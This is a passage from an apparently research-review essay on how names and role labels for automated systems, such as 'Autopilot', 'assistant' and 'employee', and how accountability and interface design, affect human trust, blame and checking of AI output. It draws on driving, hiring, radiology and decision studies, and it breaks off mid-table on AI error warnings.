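Stronger descriptions than a name do change what people believe about a system. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, showed 470 people short videos that presented language models in one of those three ways. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than those who saw the other two. However, a video makes a case for a view of the system, unlike a word in a menu.

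People's reactions to an AI also depend on the kind of mind its description suggests. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated the idea that an AI acts on its own from the idea that it can feel. Across their pooled experiments, sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did on average. A label such as "companion" may suggest both. For someone checking a budget, autonomy seems more relevant, since the ability to feel doesn't make a system better at adding up salaries.

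Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) varied the technical term people read for the same kind of decision-making system, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The studies changed almost nothing but the label, but they again measured opinions.

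However, more impressive names do not always lead people to think better of a system. Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 260 people use a chatbot that human operators secretly controlled, and described it with metaphors suggesting different levels of warmth and competence, such as a toddler or an experienced professional. The operators didn't know which metaphor each person had seen. After using the chatbot, people who had expected low competence rated it higher than people who had expected high competence. A separate study found that metaphors of high competence did attract people to try the system, so a name can make a system more appealing before people use it and lower their opinion of it afterward.

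A label can also raise suspicion from the start. In experiments that Meyers and colleagues published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, disclosing that AI had helped with a report lowered supervisors' trust in it. The experiments compared AI help with no AI help, rather than two names for an AI. Lower trust might improve oversight by leading a supervisor to check a report line by line. But she might equally mark the whole report down without checking it, which wouldn't help her tell wrong lines from correct ones.

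### What drivers infer from "Autopilot" and "Assist"

Driving research has come closer to measuring behaviour, and it has tested the word "assist". The relevant systems, classed as Level 2 on the car industry's scale of automation, steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The driver oversees an automated system much like the budget manager does, but has far less time to correct a mistake.

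*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Interviewers asked which behaviours would be safe while a Level 2 system was running. Each driver answered for two of five system names, picked at random, so each name got about 800 answers. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the interviewers did not mention the car brands or describe the systems. Of the studies here, this one best isolates the effect of a name.

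In a survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", the name Tesla uses. The figures were 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist", 27% for both BMW's "Driving Assistant Plus" and Cadillac's "Super Cruise", and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist", which Audi and Acura used. With 800 answers per name, chance would almost never produce a gap as wide as the one between "Autopilot" and the rest. More drivers also thought each of the other behaviours in the survey was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name, including taking a nap (6%, compared with 3% for the other names).

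This survey is one of the few studies to show people the word "assistant", which appears in BMW's name for its system. That name did no better or worse than "Super Cruise", which has no such word. The survey therefore gives good evidence that "Autopilot" encourages people to think they can relax, but weak evidence that "assist" or "assistant" makes them careful. "Traffic Jam Assist" may have had the lowest score because it names one narrow situation, not because it includes "assist".

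A cautious belief about a system can also be wrong. Cadillac designed "Super Cruise" for hands-free driving, with a camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead, but only about a quarter of drivers surveyed guessed from the name that they could let go of the wheel.

The order was different among people who owned the cars. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a later survey in which Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that the system made an otherwise unsafe activity safe, and ProPILOT users were the least likely. In the names-only survey, more people had thought hands-off driving safe with "ProPilot Assist" than with "Super Cruise". IIHS points to the design of the systems, the differing mix of owners, and Cadillac's television commercials, in which drivers clap along to a song. Once people have a car, a good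 deal of other information seems to affect what they expect of the system, and it may outweigh the name.

#### The cases against Tesla's names

Regulators have acted on what names lead people to expect, without waiting for evidence about how drivers behave. In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The accusation didn't rest on the names alone, because it also covered a description on Tesla's website of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

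After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV said it would not suspend the company. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has also sued the DMV over the ruling, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false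 advertising ruling*.

*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading. *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval. American drivers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

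A difference in drivers' attention between the two continents might not come from the name, because European drivers also have different roads and rules. Comparing the same drivers before and after a name change would be much more useful, especially if Tesla changed nothing else that month.

### DriveAssist and AutonoDrive

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested on a real road whether a system's name changes what drivers expect of it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, funded the experiment. The researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and put them in a Cadillac with Super Cruise, with the logos covered. They told half the drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive". Within each half,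 drivers learned to use it from a printed guide, a video or a live demonstration on the road. They then drove about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland motorway.

Singer and Jenness say they cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the rest of the presentation. The DriveAssist materials emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials emphasised what the system could do. In the AutonoDrive video, an energetic narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice, and the driver smiled with her hands behind her head and used both hands to open a bottle of water. The DriveAssist driver kept her hands in her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher threw up his hands and vouched personally for the system. Both versions contained all the important safety information and nothing false.

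After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road at all times, but their views of the system still differed a lot. The researchers described eight situations that could end in a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane, and asked whether the system would avoid the collision. AutonoDrive drivers were significantly more confident that it would in all eight, and they were probably wrong in most of them. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system.

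| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first two-minute sample | 61% | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all four samples | 77% | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four samples | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Knew after the drive that the system ignores cars to the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% |

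The differences in where drivers kept their hands and feet are statistically significant. But Cadillac built the system for hands-free driving, so a driver with her hands off the wheel and her eyes on the road was using it properly. Drivers check mostly by looking, and the five driving measures that Singer and Jenness analysed do not include where people looked. The car's camera would have limited any difference in where they looked anyway, because it sets off alerts when a driver looks away for several seconds. The posture results are evidence of reliance, and perhaps of a risk of slow reactions, but they do not show that drivers stopped monitoring.

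The study came closest to testing oversight near the eastern end of the route, where the car left the area in which Super Cruise works and handed control back with a beep and a flashing red light but no advance warning. The researchers had decided beforehand to count any response over four seconds as too slow. By that standard, the share of slow drivers did not differ significantly between the two names (p = 0.22). The table's figures for five seconds look worse for AutonoDrive, but they represent roughly eight or nine drivers, against two for the other name. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut some long delays short, and some drivers may have waited for that instruction.

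The type of training had a clearer effect on this test than the name did. Drivers who had watched a live demonstration, whichever name it used, were the least likely to take over within four seconds. They also kept their feet off the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had watched the video. An employer worried about how staff check an AI might therefore look at the sales demonstration before the product's name.

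Many AutonoDrive drivers (42%, last row of the table) noticed that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, yet the group overall still overestimated it. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading, though they did not check whether the drivers who noticed this were the ones who overestimated the system.

### From expectations to checking

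The best evidence that expectations can change monitoring comes from an experiment that did not compare names. Singer and Jenness describe a German study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who gave drivers in a simulator introductory materials that either promoted or lowered trust in an automated system. The system was at Level 3, where drivers may look away until it signals them to take over. Drivers given the trust-promoting materials spent more time looking at another task. They were less likely to step in when the system did something that might be unsafe, slower to respond when it handed over control in a critical situation, and more likely to crash.

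That result links how a system is described to people's failure to intervene, so changed expectations can change checking. But a single word may not change expectations enough. The materials in that study targeted trust directly, while a role label affects trust only through what people infer from it, and the effect shrinks along the way. In the second of three studies by Harris-Watson and colleagues, calling the AI a "teammate" rather than "support" raised its perceived agency by a third of a point out of seven. The resulting rise in trust in the AI's reliability was about a tenth of a point and not quite statistically significant. If trust only partly affects checking, an experiment would need thousands of reviewers to detect the difference. The lack of an average effect among the managers who checked identical documents is roughly what one would expect from these figures.

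A small initial effect could still matter if it lasted, which seems to depend on whether people run into the system's mistakes. Singer and Jenness summarise a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people each read an accurate, overstated or understated description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Over three drives in six weeks, the groups' beliefs moved towards the truth. Those who had read the overstated description ended up trusting the system least, much as Khadpe's participants judged a chatbot more harshly when it was presented as competent.

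On the Maryland motorway the opposite happened. The drive was easy, and the system seldom met anything it couldn't handle. The number of collision situations in which the two names led to different expectations fell from all eight to three, but only because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident. For example, the share of them who wrongly believed the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. A later study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) followed 15 drivers over ten trips and found that people tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never experienced.

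Office work can be more like driving on a motorway than driving in a simulator. A driver finds out quickly when a car drifts out of its lane, but a manager who misses a duplicated software licence may not hear about it for a year, if ever. If a flattering name leads her to check a little less, she will also find fewer of the errors that would have shown her she needed to be more careful.

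## How a role changes who people think is responsible

A role label could also change how carefully people check an AI's work without changing their opinion of its ability. A manager may believe that an "AI employee" makes as many mistakes as an "AI tool" and still read its budget less closely, because an employee seems responsible for its own mistakes. For this to happen, the label has to change how responsible people feel, and that feeling has to change how carefully they check. Most research on the first step asks people to divide blame for imagined mistakes. Fewer experiments have tested the second step, and their results are mixed.

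### When having to answer for a judgement makes people careful

The idea that responsible people check more comes largely from research on accountability, which Tetlock defines as pressure to justify one's views to others. People who expect to justify a judgement often criticise it themselves first. The budget manager might wonder, as an auditor would, whether the salary total includes the March hires, and open the ledger to find out.

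But accountability doesn't always help. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to work out when it reduces biases, has no effect, or makes them worse. Hall (2015) notes that studies have also linked accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. For it to help, people must know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, and they must respect their audience but not know its views. They must also be under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

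These conditions make sense if people want to avoid both criticism and effort. If the manager knows that the finance director loves the new system, the easiest way to satisfy him is to agree with the system. Psychologists call this the acceptability heuristic. If she has already signed the budget, she has a reason to defend it and little reason to look for errors. Careful checking becomes her best preparation only when she can't guess which answer he wants and hasn't yet given one.

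What people have to answer for also matters. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish between holding intelligence analysts accountable for how they reach conclusions and for whether those conclusions prove correct. Similarly, a manager could have to show which budget lines she traced to the ledger, or she could simply face the consequences if the budget turns out wrong. Only the first requirement specifies what she has to do when she checks the budget.

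A role label might change how accountability affects a manager, as well as her sense of whose work it is. When a firm's leaders put an AI system on the organisation chart, they also tell her that they approve of it. She then knows what some of the people she answers to think, and accountability tends to produce agreement when people know their audience's views. This is a guess, but it would explain why a formal position could matter more than a word in a software menu.

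### People take more of the blame beside an AI than beside a colleague

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would put more of the blame on the human when a shared task goes wrong, even though many people distrust AI and most would rather not blame themselves. Four experiments with 1,801 people supported this prediction.

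All four used a story about a bank where a two-member team processed loan applications. The second member was either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, without any hint about which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human (or, in all-human teams, for the first member). Some participants imagined being that person, and others judged someone else.

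| Mistake | Whose share | Beside a human | Beside an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Own | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| Falsified finances (study 2) | Someone else's | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else's | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Own | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else's | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |
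| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Own | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |

The largest difference is 14 points in the paper's summary table, but 13 when calculated from the averages in its text. The seriousness of the mistake had no clear effect. People assigned less responsibility to themselves than to others, and in the first study they assigned themselves slightly less than half even when their partner was an AI. But in every comparison, the human's share was higher with an AI partner.

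Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to choose what to do. People think of an AI as following instructions within limits set by someone else, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned the decision. In the second study, participants also rated the two members' autonomy. In the statistical analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average effect, and the other 6.8 points remained unexplained.

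That analysis is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers randomised the partner but not how autonomous it seemed, and participants rated autonomy on similar sliders right after assigning responsibility. Someone who had just put most of the blame on the human might well rate the human as more autonomous.

The experiments count against two other explanations. One is that people feel threatened by AI and take on blame to prove that they matter. Participants paired with an AI felt no clear extra threat to their self-worth, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The other is that people excuse the AI because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did attribute much less of a mind to it than to a human colleague, but those ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. So a label that makes an AI seem cleverer may not make it seem more responsible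 unless it also makes the AI seem freer to decide.

The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. In the story about falsified finances, people judging two humans mostly stayed near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 23 points when the team included an AI. If the answers followed a normal curve, about a quarter of the participants who judged the team with an AI put most of the responsibility on the AI.

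### How an "employee" label can push blame the other way

Wiles and colleagues found that managers at firms with AI on the organisation chart shifted responsibility towards the AI when it was called an "employee". The bank experiments asked a different question, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this finding.

The bank experiments compared an AI with a human, while the managers' result compares an AI employee with an AI tool. People can rank all three by how much blame each could plausibly take. A tool takes little, because people don't expect something like a spreadsheet to answer for errors. An AI employee takes more, because it has a position and seems to do the work itself, and a human colleague takes the most. On this ranking, a manager keeps more responsibility when working with an AI than with a person, but loses some of it when her firm changes the AI's role from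 tool to employee.

Research on robots gives this some support. Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* reports a North Carolina State University study in which 164 people read about workplace accidents. They usually blamed the worker when the worker was operating the robot, but the robot when it was working on its own. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found might reverse if a firm gave an AI broad authority. Calling an AI an "employee" suggests some of that authority even when the AI has no more than before.

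People who use an AI can also be compared with people who had none. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) reports that input from an AI diluted users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. An AI can thus lower a person's perceived responsibility compared with deciding without one, and raise it compared with deciding alongside a colleague.

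The two groups also differed in timing. The bank participants judged a mistake after an audit had found it, when the only question left was who was responsible. The managers had just reviewed the documents, and nobody had told them that anything had gone wrong. A manager at that stage can still pass the work to somebody else, and seeing the work as partly the AI's may make that easier.

Finally, a slider between two parties can't record that both are fully responsible, or that the bank's leadership is responsible. The managers could also give points to their team and their leaders, so a smaller share for the manager didn't necessarily mean a larger share for the AI.

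In the chart firms, managers assigned themselves about 3 points less responsibility with the AI employee than with the human one, the opposite of what the ranking predicts. The difference is too small to support a conclusion, but it gives no sign that the result from the bank stories carries over to real managers with documents in front of them.

### Tools, agents, supervisors and subordinates

Epstein and colleagues came closer to testing words alone in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), a study inspired by a portrait made with AI that Christie's had sold for more than $430,000. In one experiment, they described the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an agent that created the work. The "agent" wording made the AI seem more human-like and shifted credit and responsibility away from the artist, partly to the people who had developed the technology. This suggests that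 a manager in an office who hears "agent" might blame the vendor or the IT department instead of the software.

People can also hold an AI responsible while thinking of it as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that warned of danger. The assistant was either on or off, and the story ended in either a crash or a near miss. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately on scales from −100 to 100.

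When the car crashed, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the assistant had been on, and the assistant's 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the assistant's responsibility 137 points higher if it had been on, so it got far more credit than blame. Whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate made no difference, and participants still described it as a tool.

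A second experiment, with 194 people, used the crash story but took out the AI. Participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was on than when it was off. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool.

Calling a device an AI clearly put responsibility on the device, but it is uncertain whether it took any more off the driver than an ordinary device did. Drivers with the ordinary device also scored 17 points lower for responsibility when it was on, with a published interval of about 6 to 29 points, although the paper's main regression found no significant effect. The fall was 11 points larger with the AI, but the standard error was roughly 8, so the difference could easily be chance. Each party's responsibility was rated on a separate scale, so giving some to one party doesn't have to reduce anyone else's.

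This experiment compared "AI" with "not AI", rather than "assistant" with "tool", and its participants were judging a stranger. To learn how a role affects people's sense of their own responsibility, researchers have to give them a task to do themselves.

#### A robot called supervisor

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Hinds, Roberts and Jones had 292 students each spend about 20 minutes collecting parts from drawers with a partner who knew where the parts were. The partner was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or a robot in a metal box. The same man played all three, steering the robot and speaking for it from the next room. The written instructions called the partner the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate, and nothing else about the role changed.

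The researchers built in five problems, such as a drawer with too few green connectors. They measured reliance by checking the videos for whether students consulted the partner about each one. At the end, they gave every pair the same mixed scores, so that students could assign both credit and blame.

When the partner's role label gave it higher status, students blamed it more for errors (a correlation of 0.17) and gave it less credit (−0.13). But status had almost no relation to how responsible students felt for the task (−0.01) or how much they relied on the partner (−0.04). With this many students, a correlation of about 0.12 would have been significant. These figures combine human and robot partners, so a pattern among the robots alone could be missed. Among the robots, Hinds and colleagues found that students felt more responsible with the metal robot than with the human-like one, especially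 when the metal robot was a subordinate.

Students felt about as responsible when working with a human as with a robot, with averages of 4.81 and 4.83 on a seven-point scale, and they blamed the two about equally. These results differ from those of the bank experiments, possibly because the students knew what they and their partner had done in those 20 minutes, whereas the bank stories described only the partner and left readers to imagine the rest. The students also rated responsibility and blame with separate questions, so they could rate one partner higher without rating the other lower.

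The experiment is old, and its robots could do far less than a current AI system appears to, but it is still a useful reason to be careful about what is measured. If a firm renamed its AI a "supervisor" and then asked staff who was to blame for errors, their answers would change even if they felt and acted the same while working.

#### Telling a machine what to achieve

Changing how people hand over work can affect their conduct much more than these labels did. Köbis and colleagues (2025) used a common test of honesty in which people roll a die and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing rules for it, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

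About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with fewer than one in five of those who set a goal for a system. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* points out that goal-based delegation lets a system choose how to pursue an objective that looks acceptable. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to type a false number, and can leave it unclear, even to themselves, whether they asked for one.

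The experiment tested cheating rather than careless checking, and it changed the machine's job but not its name. Still, it shows that people behave differently when they reach a wrong result through a machine rather than on their own. A manager who tells an AI agent to "get the budget under the limit" is less directly involved when salaries go missing than one who deletes them herself.

### Whether people who feel responsible check more

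In the parts experiment, students who felt more responsible relied on their partner about as much as the other students did (a correlation of −0.06). Hinds and colleagues had expected that how responsible people felt might not track how much they relied on their partner. For example, a writer can accept every suggestion from a spell checker and still feel that the text is entirely theirs.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the link more directly. For each of two jobs, they asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

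One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that it was responsible for the decision, that European data protection law required it to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that it would have to answer questions about its reasoning. A third group read instead that similar systems make errors and that it should check all the relevant information.

| Average for the first job | Basic instructions | Responsibility | Error warning |
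|---|---|---|---|
| Checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Detail pages opened | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Correct applicants chosen (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

*Participants answered the question in the first row once, after both jobs.*

The responsibility message raised felt responsibility but had no significant effect on checking. The warning increased checking on some measures, though it did not significantly improve people's choices. The task was easy enough that every group chose more than four of the five correctly. Across all groups, participants who opened more detail pages chose better.

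These results don't rule out an effect of responsibility. With about 30 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 fewer pages opened to 8 more, a range that includes the effect of the warning. The question about responsibility was also poor. People had to say whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR", a data protection law that only one group's instructions had mentioned. That group may have recognised the law without feeling more responsible than the others.

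Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation, that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them. The same may be true of professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, and so more likely both to check and to say they felt accountable.

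Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had more success with students in a flight simulation. According to Kupfer and colleagues, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Students with no professional duty to fly well had more room to become careful than airline pilots did. A manager whose job already includes signing budgets is probably more like the pilots, so telling her again that she is responsible may add little.

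#### Less responsible and more accurate

Felt responsibility and good results can even move in opposite directions. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched over a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble ten times, and each time they had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions. One group could choose any of them, while for the other groups a support system greyed out some it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they were for the crash.

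People with only one action felt less responsible than everyone else. They were also the fastest and most accurate, but they only had to press the one button that worked, so their speed and accuracy don't show how carefully they watched the drone. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so even a small choice seems to be enough to make people feel responsible for an outcome. Yet the people with two actions were no more accurate than those with six, even though the system had already removed four wrong answers for them.

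The support system made no mistakes until the last round, so the experiment couldn't test whether people who felt responsible were better at catching its errors. It does show that how responsible people feel depends on what they can do. People with only one available action also felt that they had less of a part in causing the crash and that they understood it less. If a firm gives a manager nothing to decide, telling her she is responsible may not make her feel responsible.

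People also need to see that their checking achieves something. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors had a clear duty and plenty of freedom in how to carry it out. But the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. A better interface made the work less dull but did not remove that doubt.

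#### When the AI's answer goes on file

Accountability can also push people towards the AI's mistakes, as Tetlock's conditions would predict. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) describes an experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. On three occasions they also saw results that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's, and 12 of the 90 were wrong. In some of these sessions the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they were told that the results would be deleted.

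| Errors on the X-rays the AI got wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Ordered a needless scan when the AI called a healthy chest abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Radiologists followed the AI's wrong results more often when they thought a record would remain. Baird's explanation was that even if a doctor is right to disagree with the AI a hundred times, the one wrong disagreement is on file and "can be used against you".

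The effect of keeping the AI's results is much less certain than the effect of the wrong result itself. The Brown Daily Herald reports that keeping them increased both kinds of error, but the difference in missed cancers could have been chance (p = 0.13). The difference in needless scans was significant (p = 0.03), but only five radiologists remained in the analysis and the AI gave eight false alarms. Each percentage in the second row is therefore based on 40 readings, and the difference is about two readings. The radiologists also knew that no patient would sue.

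Still, the direction of the result fits the theory. The record made the radiologists more accountable, but they could also tell from it which answer would be easiest to defend. The budget manager would face the same pressure if her firm stored the AI's original figure beside every line she changed but did not record her reasons.

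## How instructions and interface design change checking

A hospital can choose whether to file an AI's result next to the doctor's decision, regardless of what it calls the AI. Employers can also change other parts of the procedure, such as what the AI displays, when it displays it, what reviewers read before they start, and how much work it takes to object. Researchers have tested several of these changes, and they usually recorded how people responded to the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, which few studies of labels have done.

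In signal detection analysis, a hit is a wrong answer that a person rejects, and a false alarm is a right answer that they reject. Comparing the rates of each can show whether a change made people better at telling errors from correct work, which raises d′, or just more inclined to reject answers in general, which lowers c.

### What the AI shows, and when

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's output, and then gave a final answer. Some people had a recommender, which showed its most likely category and highlighted the words for and against it. Others had an analyser, which made no recommendation but marked two likely categories and showed the evidence for and against all three. The rest had a devil's advocate, which showed only the evidence against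 the person's own answer and pointed to another category, even when the underlying model had predicted the same category as the person.

Unlike role labels such as "assistant", these roles changed what people saw. The researchers also used two models, one that got 90% of the items right and one that got 65%, and told people which figure applied. People got about 80% right without help.

With the better model, people were most accurate when it simply recommended an answer. With the worse model, the analyser group was most accurate, although only its lead over the devil's advocate group was statistically significant. When the worse model was wrong, the analyser and devil's advocate groups both made fewer mistakes than the recommender group. But the devil's advocate group also made more mistakes when the model was right. People who had correctly agreed with the model still had to read an argument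 against their answer, and some abandoned it. So the devil's advocate seems mostly to have made people more willing to reject the model's answers. With the worse model, the analyser reduced both kinds of mistake, so it seems to have helped people tell good answers from bad. With the better model, it lost that advantage, and people missed more right answers than they did with plain recommendations.

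The evidence is thin, though, because each combination of role and model had only about 23 people, and the better model was wrong on just two of the 20 items, so each person's over-reliance score with that model depends on two answers. Ma and colleagues also counted any wrong final answer on an item the model got wrong as "over-reliance", which is an odd term for people who never saw the model's answer and so could not have accepted it.

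With the better model, people also found the devil's advocate more mentally demanding and more complex than the analyser. With either model, they were reluctant to keep using it. A manager who had to read an objection to each of 200 budget lines would probably stop well before the end.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing anything from the AI. People often recommend answering first to avoid over-reliance, since those who have already made up their minds should be harder to sway. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this advice in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave a rating that matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted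 them in the third.

One group saw the AI's rating first, pressed a button to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating out of sight. This order follows usual practice with systems such as RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating.

| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
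|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 66% | 37% |
| Right when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

The first row shows how much a wrong rating can damage a judgement that people made well without it. The second row matters for oversight because it shows the decisions people made when they could see the AI's rating, and the difference there could easily be chance. People who judged first reached a good answer, but many of them abandoned it after seeing the rating.

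Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium", halfway between the witnesses and the AI. Counting only how often people accepted the AI's answer would have missed most of the harm.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. People who had already seen a wrong rating shifted their judgement towards it by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. But when participants had to confirm or modify the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of those who had seen the AI's ratings first.

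When the AI was right, seeing its rating first helped people in the first experiment but made no clear difference in the second. The order of work therefore seems to change how strongly the AI influences people's judgement, but there is no sign that it helps them tell a good rating from a bad one.

Asking people to answer first worked better in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), described by Agudo and colleagues. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing the AI's wrong suggestion followed it less often and did better. The confirm-or-modify button may explain the difference, because even people who had already judged the defendant had to start their final decision from the AI's rating instead of their own.

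Judging first also takes a lot of work. If the budget manager had to write down her own figure for all 200 lines before opening the draft, she might as well write the budget herself, but she could do it for the salary total and a few other large lines. Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person decides, the AI offers a second opinion, and someone else looks into any disagreement. They did not test this, and it would take at least as much human work as having no AI.

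### Warnings and stated error rates

A warning costs almost nothing, so it is the easiest change for an employer to try. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. People diagnosed 60 pictures with an AI's recommendations, then 25 more without them. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60:40 mix of colours.

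In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The two statements give the same information, so comparing them tests framing in the strict sense. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

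| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
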